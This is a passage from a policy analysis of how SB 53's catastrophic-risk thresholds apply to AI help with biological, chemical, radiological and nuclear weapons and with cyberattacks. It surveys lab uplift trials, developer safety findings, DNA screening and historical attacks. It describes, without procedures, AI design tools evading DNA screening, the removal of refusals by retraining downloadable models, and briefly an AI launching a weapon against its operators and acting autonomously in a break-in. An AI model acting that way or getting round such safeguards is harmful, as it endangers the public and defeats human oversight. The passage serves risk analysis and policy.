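| Zhang and colleagues | Mid-2025 models | 57 novices | Questions and computer tasks | Over 17% correct with AI, about 5% without |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | A 2025 model | 10 novices | Laboratory work with bacteria | Slight gain, not significant |
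| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 models | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |

### Why written tests and laboratory trials disagree

The two large novice studies used nearly the same generation of models, so differences between models can't explain why one found a large gain and the other did not.

One reason is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, which people learn by doing or watching and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique instead of only describing it in text.

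Novices also struggle to get useful information from a model. Experts write test questions in precise technical language, while a beginner may leave out an important detail and may not notice a wrong answer. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Even on computer tasks, novices using AI often did worse than the models alone. On one molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model scored 49 percent by itself, while novices using AI scored 25 percent.

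A written test also gives credit for each correct answer, whereas someone who gets nine steps of a laboratory procedure right and one wrong may end up with nothing.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the models also gave bad advice. This reanalysis of the trial's conversations and laboratory notebooks, by the biosecurity organization SecureBio and RAND, concentrated on the DNA assembly task. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 before doing any laboratory work, and a model with enough information should have been able to choose for them.

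The original analysis may have overstated how much a lack of hands-on skill held back the AI group. It counted 56 of the group's 77 people as having requested the correct pieces, and only 12 (21 percent of the 56) finished the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29).

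The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, in which case others would have failed even with good advice. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the claim that the novices failed because they lacked laboratory skill. It also suggests that the trial's result may not hold for newer models, since Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. In November 2026 they still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work.

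Both laboratory trials recruited novices, and no published one appears to have tested AI assistance with people who have moderate or advanced training. Such people may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can spot wrong answers and already have some hands-on skill. There are far fewer of them, but each would need much less help to become dangerous.

### What developers conclude about their own models

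Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it could replace expert researchers working on new weapons, or greatly speed up their work.

In June 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 above the first threshold and below the second in its system card, the safety document published with a model. It called the judgment about new weapons "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also concluded that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion on both thresholds in the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

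*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review that quotes the biology findings in the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, reports that this model did not trigger the CB-2 threshold either. Anthropic had teams work with the model on difficult research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants on that problem, 13 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analyzing data, but it overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

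The 15-day figure is an estimate, and participants who have just used a tool may exaggerate how much they needed it. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision on CB-2 but objects that the company hasn't made clear what result would have led to the opposite decision. Anthropic also changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons during the year, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026). It is hard for outsiders to tell how close a model is to crossing a threshold that changes and has no stated test.

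OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 when it began treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

A company that has concluded its model could significantly help someone make a known weapon can hardly call that danger unforeseeable. Whether the model poses a catastrophic risk under SB 53 then depends largely on its safeguards.

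Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial biomedical work can apply for access to Mythos. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85 percent fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocked requests had been harmless. Anthropic continued to block work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

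Published studies don't show clearly how well such safeguards work. Of the participants who used AI in Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 percent gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. But those were mid-2025 models, and only 11 percent of participants used Claude Opus 4, the one with Anthropic's stricter protections. Safeguards also offer little protection once a developer lets people download a model, because users can retrain it to stop refusing.

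Some of the people who bring dangerous questions to chatbots are trained scientists. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*. The company blocked the work, though Gounder, a physician, points out that no law required it to. The cases don't establish that any of the scientists intended harm.

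### Materials, DNA screening and design models

Even a perfect AI adviser cannot supply physical materials. The Active Site trial did not test the effect of this limit, because the researchers provided the laboratory, the equipment and all the ingredients.

The best-known control on materials is DNA-synthesis screening. Specialized companies make genetic material to order, which saves researchers slow work. Companies that screen compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. Screening can stop an attacker regardless of which AI model they used, so it is a useful second barrier when a model's safeguards fail.

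Screening orders for genetic material works only if companies do it everywhere. The Belfer Center, a policy research center at Harvard, recommends that the US require screening of all orders longer than 50 nucleotides (the units of a genetic sequence), including those from private companies. Sellers would have to verify their customers and report any who fail the check. The center also proposes a central system to detect suspicious orders split among several companies, which no single seller could see in full.

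AI may make screening harder. Biological design models are AI programs that learn from genetic or protein data and propose new sequences. Scientists use them to develop drugs and vaccines. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that such tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After companies updated the software, it caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins to test whether they were still harmful. Screeners can evidently adapt, but they now have to recognize what a sequence does as well as what it resembles.

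Design models alone would usually fall outside SB 53 because they are not general-purpose. They have also been difficult to use without training, but *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an analysis from the British research organization GovAI, argues that this barrier is weakening. General AI agents can increasingly run some design work on their own, which lets more people use these tools, and agents let experts test far more designs. General models can also help users remove the safeguards from design tools. When a frontier model operates a design tool for an attacker, the frontier model's own contribution could count as expert-level assistance under the statute.

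For now, design models probably help skilled attackers more than novices. A novice who can't make a known virus gains little from a new design, which may not work and has no published instructions. A design model could make screening less effective against a well-funded team and help the team make an agent more harmful than any in nature.

### Production and release

An attacker with knowledge and materials still has to make something that works, keep it working and expose people to it. Aum Shinrikyo failed to do this despite having laboratories and several years. An attacker also has few safe ways to test a weapon before using it.

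The trial evidence covers only part of this. Active Site's participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project, so Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the successful ones could set up a laboratory or carry out a complete project alone. None of the tasks involved spreading anything. Completion rates were low even though every ingredient was available, which shows how much skill the earlier stages demand.

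AI could help attackers plan a release, but the published evidence is limited and mostly discouraging for them. RAND's teams and Anthropic's specialists wrote plans that graders found flawed.

Production and release also matter less for a contagious disease than for a toxin or a disease that does not spread between people, because early victims infect others and the attacker does not have to expose every victim directly.

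### Three objections and the replies

MIT Technology Review's Japanese-language article *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) notes that many scientists consider existing precautions adequate. Skeptics of the threat usually argue that making a biological weapon takes hands-on skill, that there are few motivated attackers, and that the information is available elsewhere.

One objection is that no chatbot can teach the tacit knowledge that laboratory work demands. Seven scientists at SecureBio, with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, dispute this in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak et al., 2026). They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that relying on attackers' inexperience is a poor security strategy. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow human cells, a task that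 the researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Yet about 94 percent of all participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks. Hands-on skill is a real barrier to a beginner with two months, but it would be a weaker one for somebody with two years or a group that could recruit a trained biologist.

Some object that hardly anyone wants to cause an epidemic, which could kill the attacker's own family and supporters. The historical record supports this, since biological attacks have been rare even though thousands of scientists could have attempted one. The usual reply is that one attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe, and that AI increases the number of people who could carry out an attack. This reply assumes that AI makes large numbers of people more capable, which the laboratory trials have not shown for mid-2025 models. A model that helps only trained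 specialists would add fewer potential attackers, though they would be better equipped.

AI gave no further advantage in the virology task where participants received the key paper, which supports the objection that chatbots repeat what libraries and search engines already offer. In most of the other tasks, however, novices who had the whole internet but no AI did much worse than those with AI. Information that SB 53 would treat as public is still of little use to people who can't find or understand it.

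### How far beyond the threshold an attack could go

A contagious disease can keep spreading long after an attack without further action by the attacker, whereas an explosion or a chemical release harms the people within reach and its toll soon stops growing.

Suppose an outbreak starts with one person, and each infected person infects two others on average. After ten rounds of transmission about 2,000 people have caught the disease, and after 20 rounds about two million have. Immunity, treatment and changes in behavior slow a real epidemic, and most pathogens spread less readily or die out. But if a disease spreads this well and kills one patient in a hundred, it causes about 20 deaths after ten rounds and 20,000 after 20. The final toll depends at least as much on how quickly people detect and contain the outbreak as on the size of the release.

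Public health measures therefore belong in the threat model. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic calls for investment in disease surveillance, stockpiles and the capacity to respond. It notes that these defenses take years to build, so governments cannot wait for an attack to start.

Researchers who study this scenario usually consider events far larger than the legal threshold requires. A common benchmark is an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, about 2,000 times SB 53's 50-person threshold. At the Department of Transportation's value of $13.7 million per death, 100,000 deaths come to $1.37 trillion, more than 1,000 times the law's damage threshold.

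Because a biological attack could kill so many people, even a small chance of one can mean a large expected loss. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from GovAI, considers a scenario in which AI systems increase the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a fairly complex virus by ten percentage points, and also help them plan an attack. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent. That increase would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in harm.

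Dividing 12,000 deaths by the added probability of 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the estimate depends heavily on how deadly the report assumes such an epidemic would be. It also depends on an increase in ability that the Active Site trial did not find.

### Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

Turning test results into a probability of attack requires judging every premise at once. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a paper on how far the tests are from an estimate of real-world risk. Some researchers have tried to get from test results to such an estimate by asking forecasters.

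In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. It asked them how likely it was that human action would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent. The median forecast was 1.5 percent if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. With countermeasures, chiefly mandatory DNA-synthesis screening and stronger safeguards on AI models, the forecast fell back to about 0.4 percent.

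| Condition | Median yearly risk | Chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| Models have the stated abilities | 1.5% | 14% |
| Models have those abilities, with countermeasures | 0.4% | 4% |

The ten-year figures assume that the yearly risk stays constant. On these numbers, AI would add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, and countermeasures would remove more than 90% of the added risk.

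The institute later surveyed 77 people about the Active Site trial: 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the group overestimated the AI's help. The median forecast was that 12 percent of participants would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30 and 40 percent, while superforecasters predicted 8 and 16 percent. These results are a reason for caution about the earlier survey, which relied mainly on subject experts.

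The respondents also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent; 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. In the original group, a quarter had put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter had put it at 1 percent or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

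The survey also asked how the results of a future trial would change the risk of an outbreak. If 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median estimate rose to 0.7 percent. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would only about double the risk, presumably because materials, motives and release would remain obstacles. If half of all novices succeeded, the median was 1.3 percent. Respondents expected lower success rates if the trial were repeated, with median forecasts of 7 percent with AI in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low, since Parry and colleagues note that models' scores on written tests have outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

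None of these figures is the probability of a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. The outbreak forecasts include accidents, such as laboratory leaks, and epidemics in which AI played no part, so they overstate the risk from AI-assisted weapons. But they leave out attacks that harm between 51 and 100,000 people, which the law also covers. No published forecast appears to estimate the risk of these smaller attacks, which include the kind most like the anthrax letters.

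## Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

The state laws list biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons in one clause. A chemical weapon poisons people. A radiological weapon, such as a "dirty bomb", scatters radioactive material, often with an ordinary explosive. A nuclear weapon gets its far larger explosion from splitting or fusing atoms. Armies and emergency planners have long treated the four types together, partly because responders need similar protective clothing and detectors for them. SB 53's drafters seem to have adopted this grouping without making a separate case for each type.

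The committee argues that a frontier model might supply the expert knowledge such weapons require. This argument fits biological weapons best and chemical weapons fairly well. It fits radiological and nuclear weapons less well because an AI model can't supply the materials they require. A radiological attacker mainly lacks radioactive material, and a nuclear attacker lacks material that only governments have ever produced.

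### What stops a chemical attack

A chemical attacker has to get the ingredients, make the poison without being killed by it, and deliver a harmful dose to many people at once. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, governments control trade in known agents and many of their ingredients, and suppliers can report suspicious orders to the police. Gas thins out in open air and doesn't multiply as a pathogen does, so harming many more people takes much more of it or a better way to spread it.

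Even so, chemical weapons are easier to make than biological ones. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of Aum Shinrikyo, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained person can "follow the recipe" to make a chemical agent (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Aum's record supports this. Its biological attacks failed, but it killed people in two attacks with the nerve agent sarin.

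Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, so an AI model would probably have added little to what the group already knew. A model could be more useful to a group without a chemist, because it could explain unfamiliar steps and help find mistakes. It could not make the ingredients easier to buy or the product safer to handle.

States can kill more people because they have stockpiles and aircraft. *Acute Health Effects and Outcome Following Sarin Gas Attacks in Khan Shaykhun* reports that an air attack on the town, in Syria, killed at least 74 people and injured more than 557 in April 2017. It was the deadliest chemical attack of the Syrian war after the one on Ghouta in 2013. For a group without a state's resources, dozens of deaths and hundreds or thousands of injuries look like a realistic upper range, though a release in a crowded, enclosed place could be worse.

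### Aum Shinrikyo and the meaning of "serious injury"

On June 27, 1994, Aum members released sarin in a residential neighborhood of Matsumoto, a Japanese city of 300,000 people. They chose it because three judges hearing a lawsuit lived in a dormitory there, according to Olson (1999) in *Aum Shinrikyo*. The attack killed eight people and injured about 660, according to Sugiyama, Matsuoka and colleagues (2020) in *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*. *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack*, a review of earlier studies, gives lower figures of seven deaths and 272 people treated on the day.

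On March 20, 1995, five members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. The police counted 13 deaths, and 6,226 people filed injury reports. Although this is the best-known act of chemical terrorism, it would fall far short of SB 53's threshold if the law counted only deaths.

*Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers, 2014) counts 12 dead, 54 severely injured, 980 moderately affected and more than 5,000 others who sought medical help. Whether the attack would have met the casualty threshold depends on which of these injuries count as "serious".

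| Injuries that count as serious | Total, including 12 deaths | More than 50? | More than 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | No | No |
| Severe | 66 | Yes | No |
| Severe and moderate | 1,046 | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone who sought help | More than 6,000 | Yes | Yes |

On the natural reading, which counts severe injuries, the Tokyo attack clears the threshold by 15 people. It would have fallen short under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, which required more than 100 people. A repeat of the attack, planned with expert-level help from a model, would therefore qualify only because the figure was halved.

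A court would still have to decide what makes an injury serious. It might borrow from California's criminal law, which defines serious bodily injury to include "protracted loss or impairment of function" of an organ. That definition could cover people who seemed only mildly hurt at first. Most Tokyo victims had mild symptoms that reportedly disappeared within a month, but Sugiyama and colleagues found lasting complaints among 747 survivors who answered questionnaires between 2000 and 2009. About 80 percent said their eyes tired easily, and 60 to 70 percent reported blurred vision, compared with 2.3 percent of Japanese men in their forties in a national survey.

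These survivors were 12 percent of the total, their symptoms were self-reported, and people with lasting symptoms may have been more likely to respond. But the threshold is low enough that serious injuries among a small share of the victims would meet it. Fourteen years after the attack, 25.8 percent of the 302 people who responded that year, or about 78 people, still had a high score on a screening test for post-traumatic stress. They would count toward the threshold if a court accepted psychological harm as a serious injury.

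Matsumoto is harder to classify because the published totals do not show how many of the injuries were serious. With eight deaths, at least 43 would have to be serious for the attack to meet the threshold.

### Forty thousand candidate molecules

The best-known experiment on AI and chemical weapons began when a Swiss government laboratory asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to give a talk on how people could misuse its technology. The company's chief executive reproduces the resulting 2022 paper in a later presentation (Ekins, in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*).

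The company's software proposes new molecules and scores them with machine-learning models. Normally, a predicted effect on a disease raises a molecule's score and predicted toxicity lowers it. The researchers changed the scoring so that predicted toxicity raised it too. In less than six hours, the software generated 40,000 molecules that scored within the range the researchers had chosen. These included VX, one of the most toxic nerve agents known, and several other known chemical weapons. Many of the new molecules were predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

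King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) confirms that the researchers did not make any of the molecules, so the toxicity figures were predictions from a statistical model. Such a model is least reliable for molecules unlike those it was trained on. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a recent review of AI in cancer-drug design, rightly notes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such software but did not show that the new molecules were poisonous.

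A list of molecules is far from a weapon for other reasons too. Some of the molecules may be impossible to make, or may need ingredients that nobody sells. Others may break down in storage or fail to reach people in a harmful dose. Suppose that one in a hundred of the 40,000 molecules was as toxic as predicted and also practical to make. An attacker would need a well-equipped laboratory and a lot of time to find those 400. Drug companies face the same problem, and most of their promising candidates fail.

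An attacker also has little need for a new poison. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) mocked the fear of AI-designed agents "as if we didn't already have enough of them". Aum used an agent that German chemists had discovered in the 1930s. This argument is persuasive for terrorists but less so for a state with its own chemists, which might want an agent that inspectors' instruments do not recognize. The Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but customs officers and suppliers work largely from lists of known chemicals.

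The 2022 paper raised the more practical concern that many companies make chemicals to order with few checks on new and extremely toxic ones. The researchers withheld details of their method. Ekins says the journal's editor and reviewers cut more, and he still asks whether the work should have been published.

As with biological design models, SB 53 would be relevant only if a general-purpose model ran the software for an attacker or explained how to make one of the results.

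### Laboratories that run themselves

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Convention, asked 15 experts to examine AI during 2025. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers the combination of software that plans how to make a chemical and laboratories that carry out the plan. This development could matter more than new molecules.

Customers of a cloud laboratory send instructions over the internet, and robots at the provider's site do the physical work. In a "self-driving" laboratory, AI also chooses the next experiment based on the last result. Either kind could reduce the need for hands-on skill, the barrier that held back the novices in the biology trials. The OPCW experts also warn that checks on who buys chemicals and equipment may give "only a partial picture" if the customer never handles either.

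For now, this is mostly a forecast. The experts reviewed published work and heard 26 presentations, but did not test whether anyone could misuse such a laboratory. Automated laboratories remain most common in advanced research, and the report cites a RAND study that identified only 15 cloud-laboratory organizations. An attacker would also have to trust a company that can inspect and record every order. The experts recommend that the OPCW draw up warning signs of misuse and keep a list of companies that sell AI planning tools, since some barely check their users.

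Cloud laboratories are therefore a new route that governments could watch more easily than a private workshop, provided that the operators verify their customers.

### Radiological weapons

The main obstacle to a dirty bomb is obtaining enough radioactive material and surviving contact with it. Hospitals, industry and researchers use such material, so it is much more widely available than the material for a nuclear weapon. The rest of the task takes comparatively little science, so AI has less to contribute. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, focuses on the security and licensing of the material in *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2019) and later reports. GAO wrote in 2022 that weak licensing made it relatively easy for criminals to obtain small quantities. If so, the total risk may be considerable while AI adds little to it.

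Nobody is known to have set off a dirty bomb in an attack, so damage estimates come from models. According to Carpenter and colleagues, the Treasury's insurance exercise has included a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. The published estimates below are for other hypothetical attacks.

| Invented attack | Estimated cost | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Financial district of Los Angeles | Just over $1 billion at first, nearly $16 billion over ten years | Few |
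| Ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach | Roughly $20 billion for the first month of closure | Few at first, then tens to hundreds of cancer cases |
| Large dirty bomb | About $30 billion | 1,500, from the evacuation |
| Considerably smaller dirty bomb | $24 billion | 800, from the evacuation |

The last two rows come from studies that GAO cited in 2019, done by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory. The smaller bomb causes 80 percent as much damage as the larger one, so cost seems to depend less on the amount of material than on where it lands and how much of a city people have to leave. For example, in a 2019 accident, a small quantity of radioactive material escaped at a hospital, and clean-up and other costs came to $150 million for that building. At that rate, contaminating seven such buildings would cost more than $1 billion.

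The radiation itself would probably kill few people. The deaths in the Sandia estimates come from the evacuation, so they depend heavily on how officials and the public respond. These deaths would probably still count under SB 53, which covers deaths "arising from" the incident, and they would exceed the casualty threshold many times over.

It is less certain whether the costs would count toward the threshold. Contamination that makes a building unusable is property damage in the ordinary sense, but much of the estimated cost comes from other losses. In the Los Angeles study, by a team that included researchers from CREATE, a University of Southern California center on the economics of terrorism, the initial figure of just over $1 billion combines injuries, clean-up and closed businesses, so property damage alone could fall below the threshold. The remaining $15 billion or so reflects how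 fear would change people's behavior. The team showed 625 people mock news reports of the attack and asked what they would do. Six months after the attack, 41 percent would still not consider shopping or dining in the district, and employees would on average want 25 percent more pay to return to work there.

The drafting history of SB 53 suggests that a court might exclude lost business, which makes up most of that. The $20 billion port estimate has the same problem, since the University of Southern California attributes it to the shutdown. A large dirty bomb would very likely meet the $1 billion threshold through contamination alone, while a small one might meet it only if courts counted economic disruption.

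US agencies have a similar disagreement about what to protect against. According to GAO in 2024, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses radioactive material, bases its rules on certain deaths and health effects and does not consider wider economic damage. Two other federal agencies consider it and run programs to secure material that the commission's rules leave vulnerable. The commission had not carried out 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made since 2012. Responding to GAO's 2019 report, the commission cited a government task force that had found no significant security gaps that agencies were not already addressing. SB 53 is closer to GAO's view because it has a separate threshold for monetary damage.

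### Nuclear weapons and the fissile-material barrier

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction and in practice is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the kind a bomb needs, and concentrating it takes a large industrial plant. Plutonium comes from reactors, and separating it from spent fuel takes another specialized and highly radioactive plant. Governments guard their stocks, and international inspectors monitor most civilian facilities.

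Aum Shinrikyo sought both nuclear and chemical weapons, and *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) treats both efforts as engineering projects. The movement had money and scientists and looked for uranium in Australia, but it never came close to building a nuclear bomb, and no other non-state group has ever built one.

In the pathway formula, the difficulty of getting fissile material caps the chance of success, however much AI helps with the other steps. A model could raise that cap only by helping someone steal or produce the material, and that person would still have to get past guards or obtain plants and fuel. A government that already has the plants might gain more, because a model could help its engineers solve problems faster. That would be nuclear proliferation, which would take years to lead to an explosion, if it ever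 did.

Nuclear terrorism could cause harm far beyond either threshold. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 killed at least tens of thousands of people, and many modern weapons are much more powerful. Nuclear terrorism therefore deserves attention even if it is very unlikely, but the best protection is to secure nuclear material, regardless of what chatbots can explain.

### AI in nuclear command

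Another risk is that governments that already have nuclear weapons could use AI to interpret warnings of an attack, recommend a response or, at the extreme, launch without a human decision. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An AI system that gave a more convincing false warning, or left an officer less time to question it, could remove this human check. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

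SB 53 barely covers this scenario. Warning software built for one purpose is not a frontier model. If an army used a general-purpose model, a mistaken warning would hardly be "expert-level assistance" in releasing a weapon, and the model would not have evaded anyone's control. A human who acted on the warning would also be overseeing the model, at least formally. The law's exception for lawful federal activity would probably exclude most remaining cases in the United States. The law would come closer to applying if a model launched a weapon against its operators' wishes, but that is a loss-of-control scenario.

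State lawmakers had reason not to address this, since they have no authority over nuclear forces. As a result, though, "nuclear" in the definition mainly covers a private group building a bomb with a chatbot's help, which is the least plausible route to a nuclear catastrophe involving AI.

### What developers and governments have tested

Much less test evidence has been published on these weapons than on biological ones. No published trial appears to have compared how novices perform weapons-relevant laboratory chemistry with and without AI, as researchers have done for laboratory work with harmless viruses. Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Mythos 5 and people with basic technical training covers both chemical and biological weapons, but most of the published evidence for it concerns biology.

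Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear arsenal, to test its models for nuclear and radiological risks. The company does not publish the results. Secrecy is hard to avoid because much of the knowledge needed to judge whether an answer would help a bomb-maker is classified. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical abilities as a main category but puts nuclear and radiological ones in a lower tier for further research.

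SB 53 allows such secrecy. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that a developer can redact its published documents to protect public safety or national security, as long as it describes the character of the redactions and the reasons for them where it can. Outsiders can therefore learn that a company assessed nuclear risk without learning what it found.

### Which weapons a law should list

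The laws, companies and politicians disagree about which of the four types belong on the list.

| Text or statement | Biological | Chemical | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws; FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Lower tier | Lower tier |
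| Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework | Yes | No | No | No |
| Senator Ted Cruz, September 2026 | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

Anthropic explains its choice by saying that its framework covers risks where the harm would be severe and difficult to reverse, and where frontier models could plausibly enable it in the near term. Nuclear weapons clearly fail the last condition, and radiological weapons probably do too. Chemical weapons are less clear-cut, because AI help with them is plausible and Anthropic tests its own models for it. But a chemical attack doesn't spread like an epidemic, so a company concerned with the very largest disasters could reasonably rank it lower.

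That reasoning fits poorly with the SB 53 threshold that Anthropic recommends, because an attack like the one in Tokyo would probably meet it. The framework requires testing only for its listed categories, so a developer would not have to test in advance whether its model could help with such an attack. It would, however, have to report one within 15 days of discovering the harm.

Cruz's phrase about biological or nuclear threats, as reported by Gold, came from a social media post, so it may have been shorthand. Taken literally, it covers the two types of weapon that could kill the most people, whether or not AI makes them easier to build. It would leave out chemical weapons, which are the most realistic means of causing just over 50 casualties, and radiological weapons, which could most easily cause more than $1 billion in damage with few direct deaths.

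Listing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in a disclosure law adds little burden, because a company can explain briefly why its model adds almost nothing to nuclear risk. The burden is greater in a law that requires outside testing or lets officials block a release, because few evaluators have the right knowledge and security clearances. Even in that kind of law, there is much less reason to drop chemical weapons than nuclear ones, because a chemical attack needs no material that only states can make, and Aum Shinrikyo, a private group, has already carried one out.

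## Cyberattacks directed by people using AI

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter or disrupt computer systems without permission, usually for theft, spying or sabotage. Hackers don't need materials that a supplier could refuse to sell, and an AI model can do much of the hacking as well as explain it. People still choose the targets in nearly all reported attacks that involve AI. Scenarios in which a model acts on its own, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, depend on different assumptions.

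For people to cause a catastrophe this way, four things have to be true:

1. AI models find or exploit software flaws much faster than people can alone.
2. Attackers get models that can do this.
3. Defenders do not fix flaws or stop intrusions fast enough to keep up.
4. Many victims fail together, so that a single incident passes the legal threshold.

SB 53 has separate thresholds for casualties and financial damage. Cyberattacks caused more than $1 billion in damage years before AI could help attackers much, but nobody has shown that a single attack killed more than 50 people.

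### Attacks that cost more than $1 billion

In June 2017, a malicious program called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian software company to businesses around the world. Its purpose was destruction, though it looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The White House blamed the Russian military, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Global losses exceeded $10 billion, according to Minárik's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-accredited research center.

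That figure comes from a White House estimate, apparently without a published breakdown. Six of the largest corporate victims reported losses totaling about $2.3 billion, including $870 million at the drug company Merck. Axios also cites an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. If that meant financial losses, Ukraine would have lost $8 billion, or about 7 percent of its yearly output at the time, so ESET was more likely counting infected machines. The companies' figures mix different kinds of loss. The shipping company Maersk reported $200 million to $300 million, which the Council on Foreign Relations says includes both lost revenue and clean-up costs. Merck had to stop production and borrow vaccine from a US emergency stockpile.

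The Treasury cites an estimate that WannaCry, which struck a month before NotPetya, caused about $4 billion in damage. Both exploited a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, on machines whose owners had not installed the update.

The clearest figures come from the February 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims for American hospitals and pharmacies. The attack cost its parent company, UnitedHealth, $3.09 billion that year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*. Direct response costs made up $2.2 billion and business disruption $867 million. These figures leave out the losses of hospitals and doctors who could not get paid. UnitedHealth lent them $9.03 billion.

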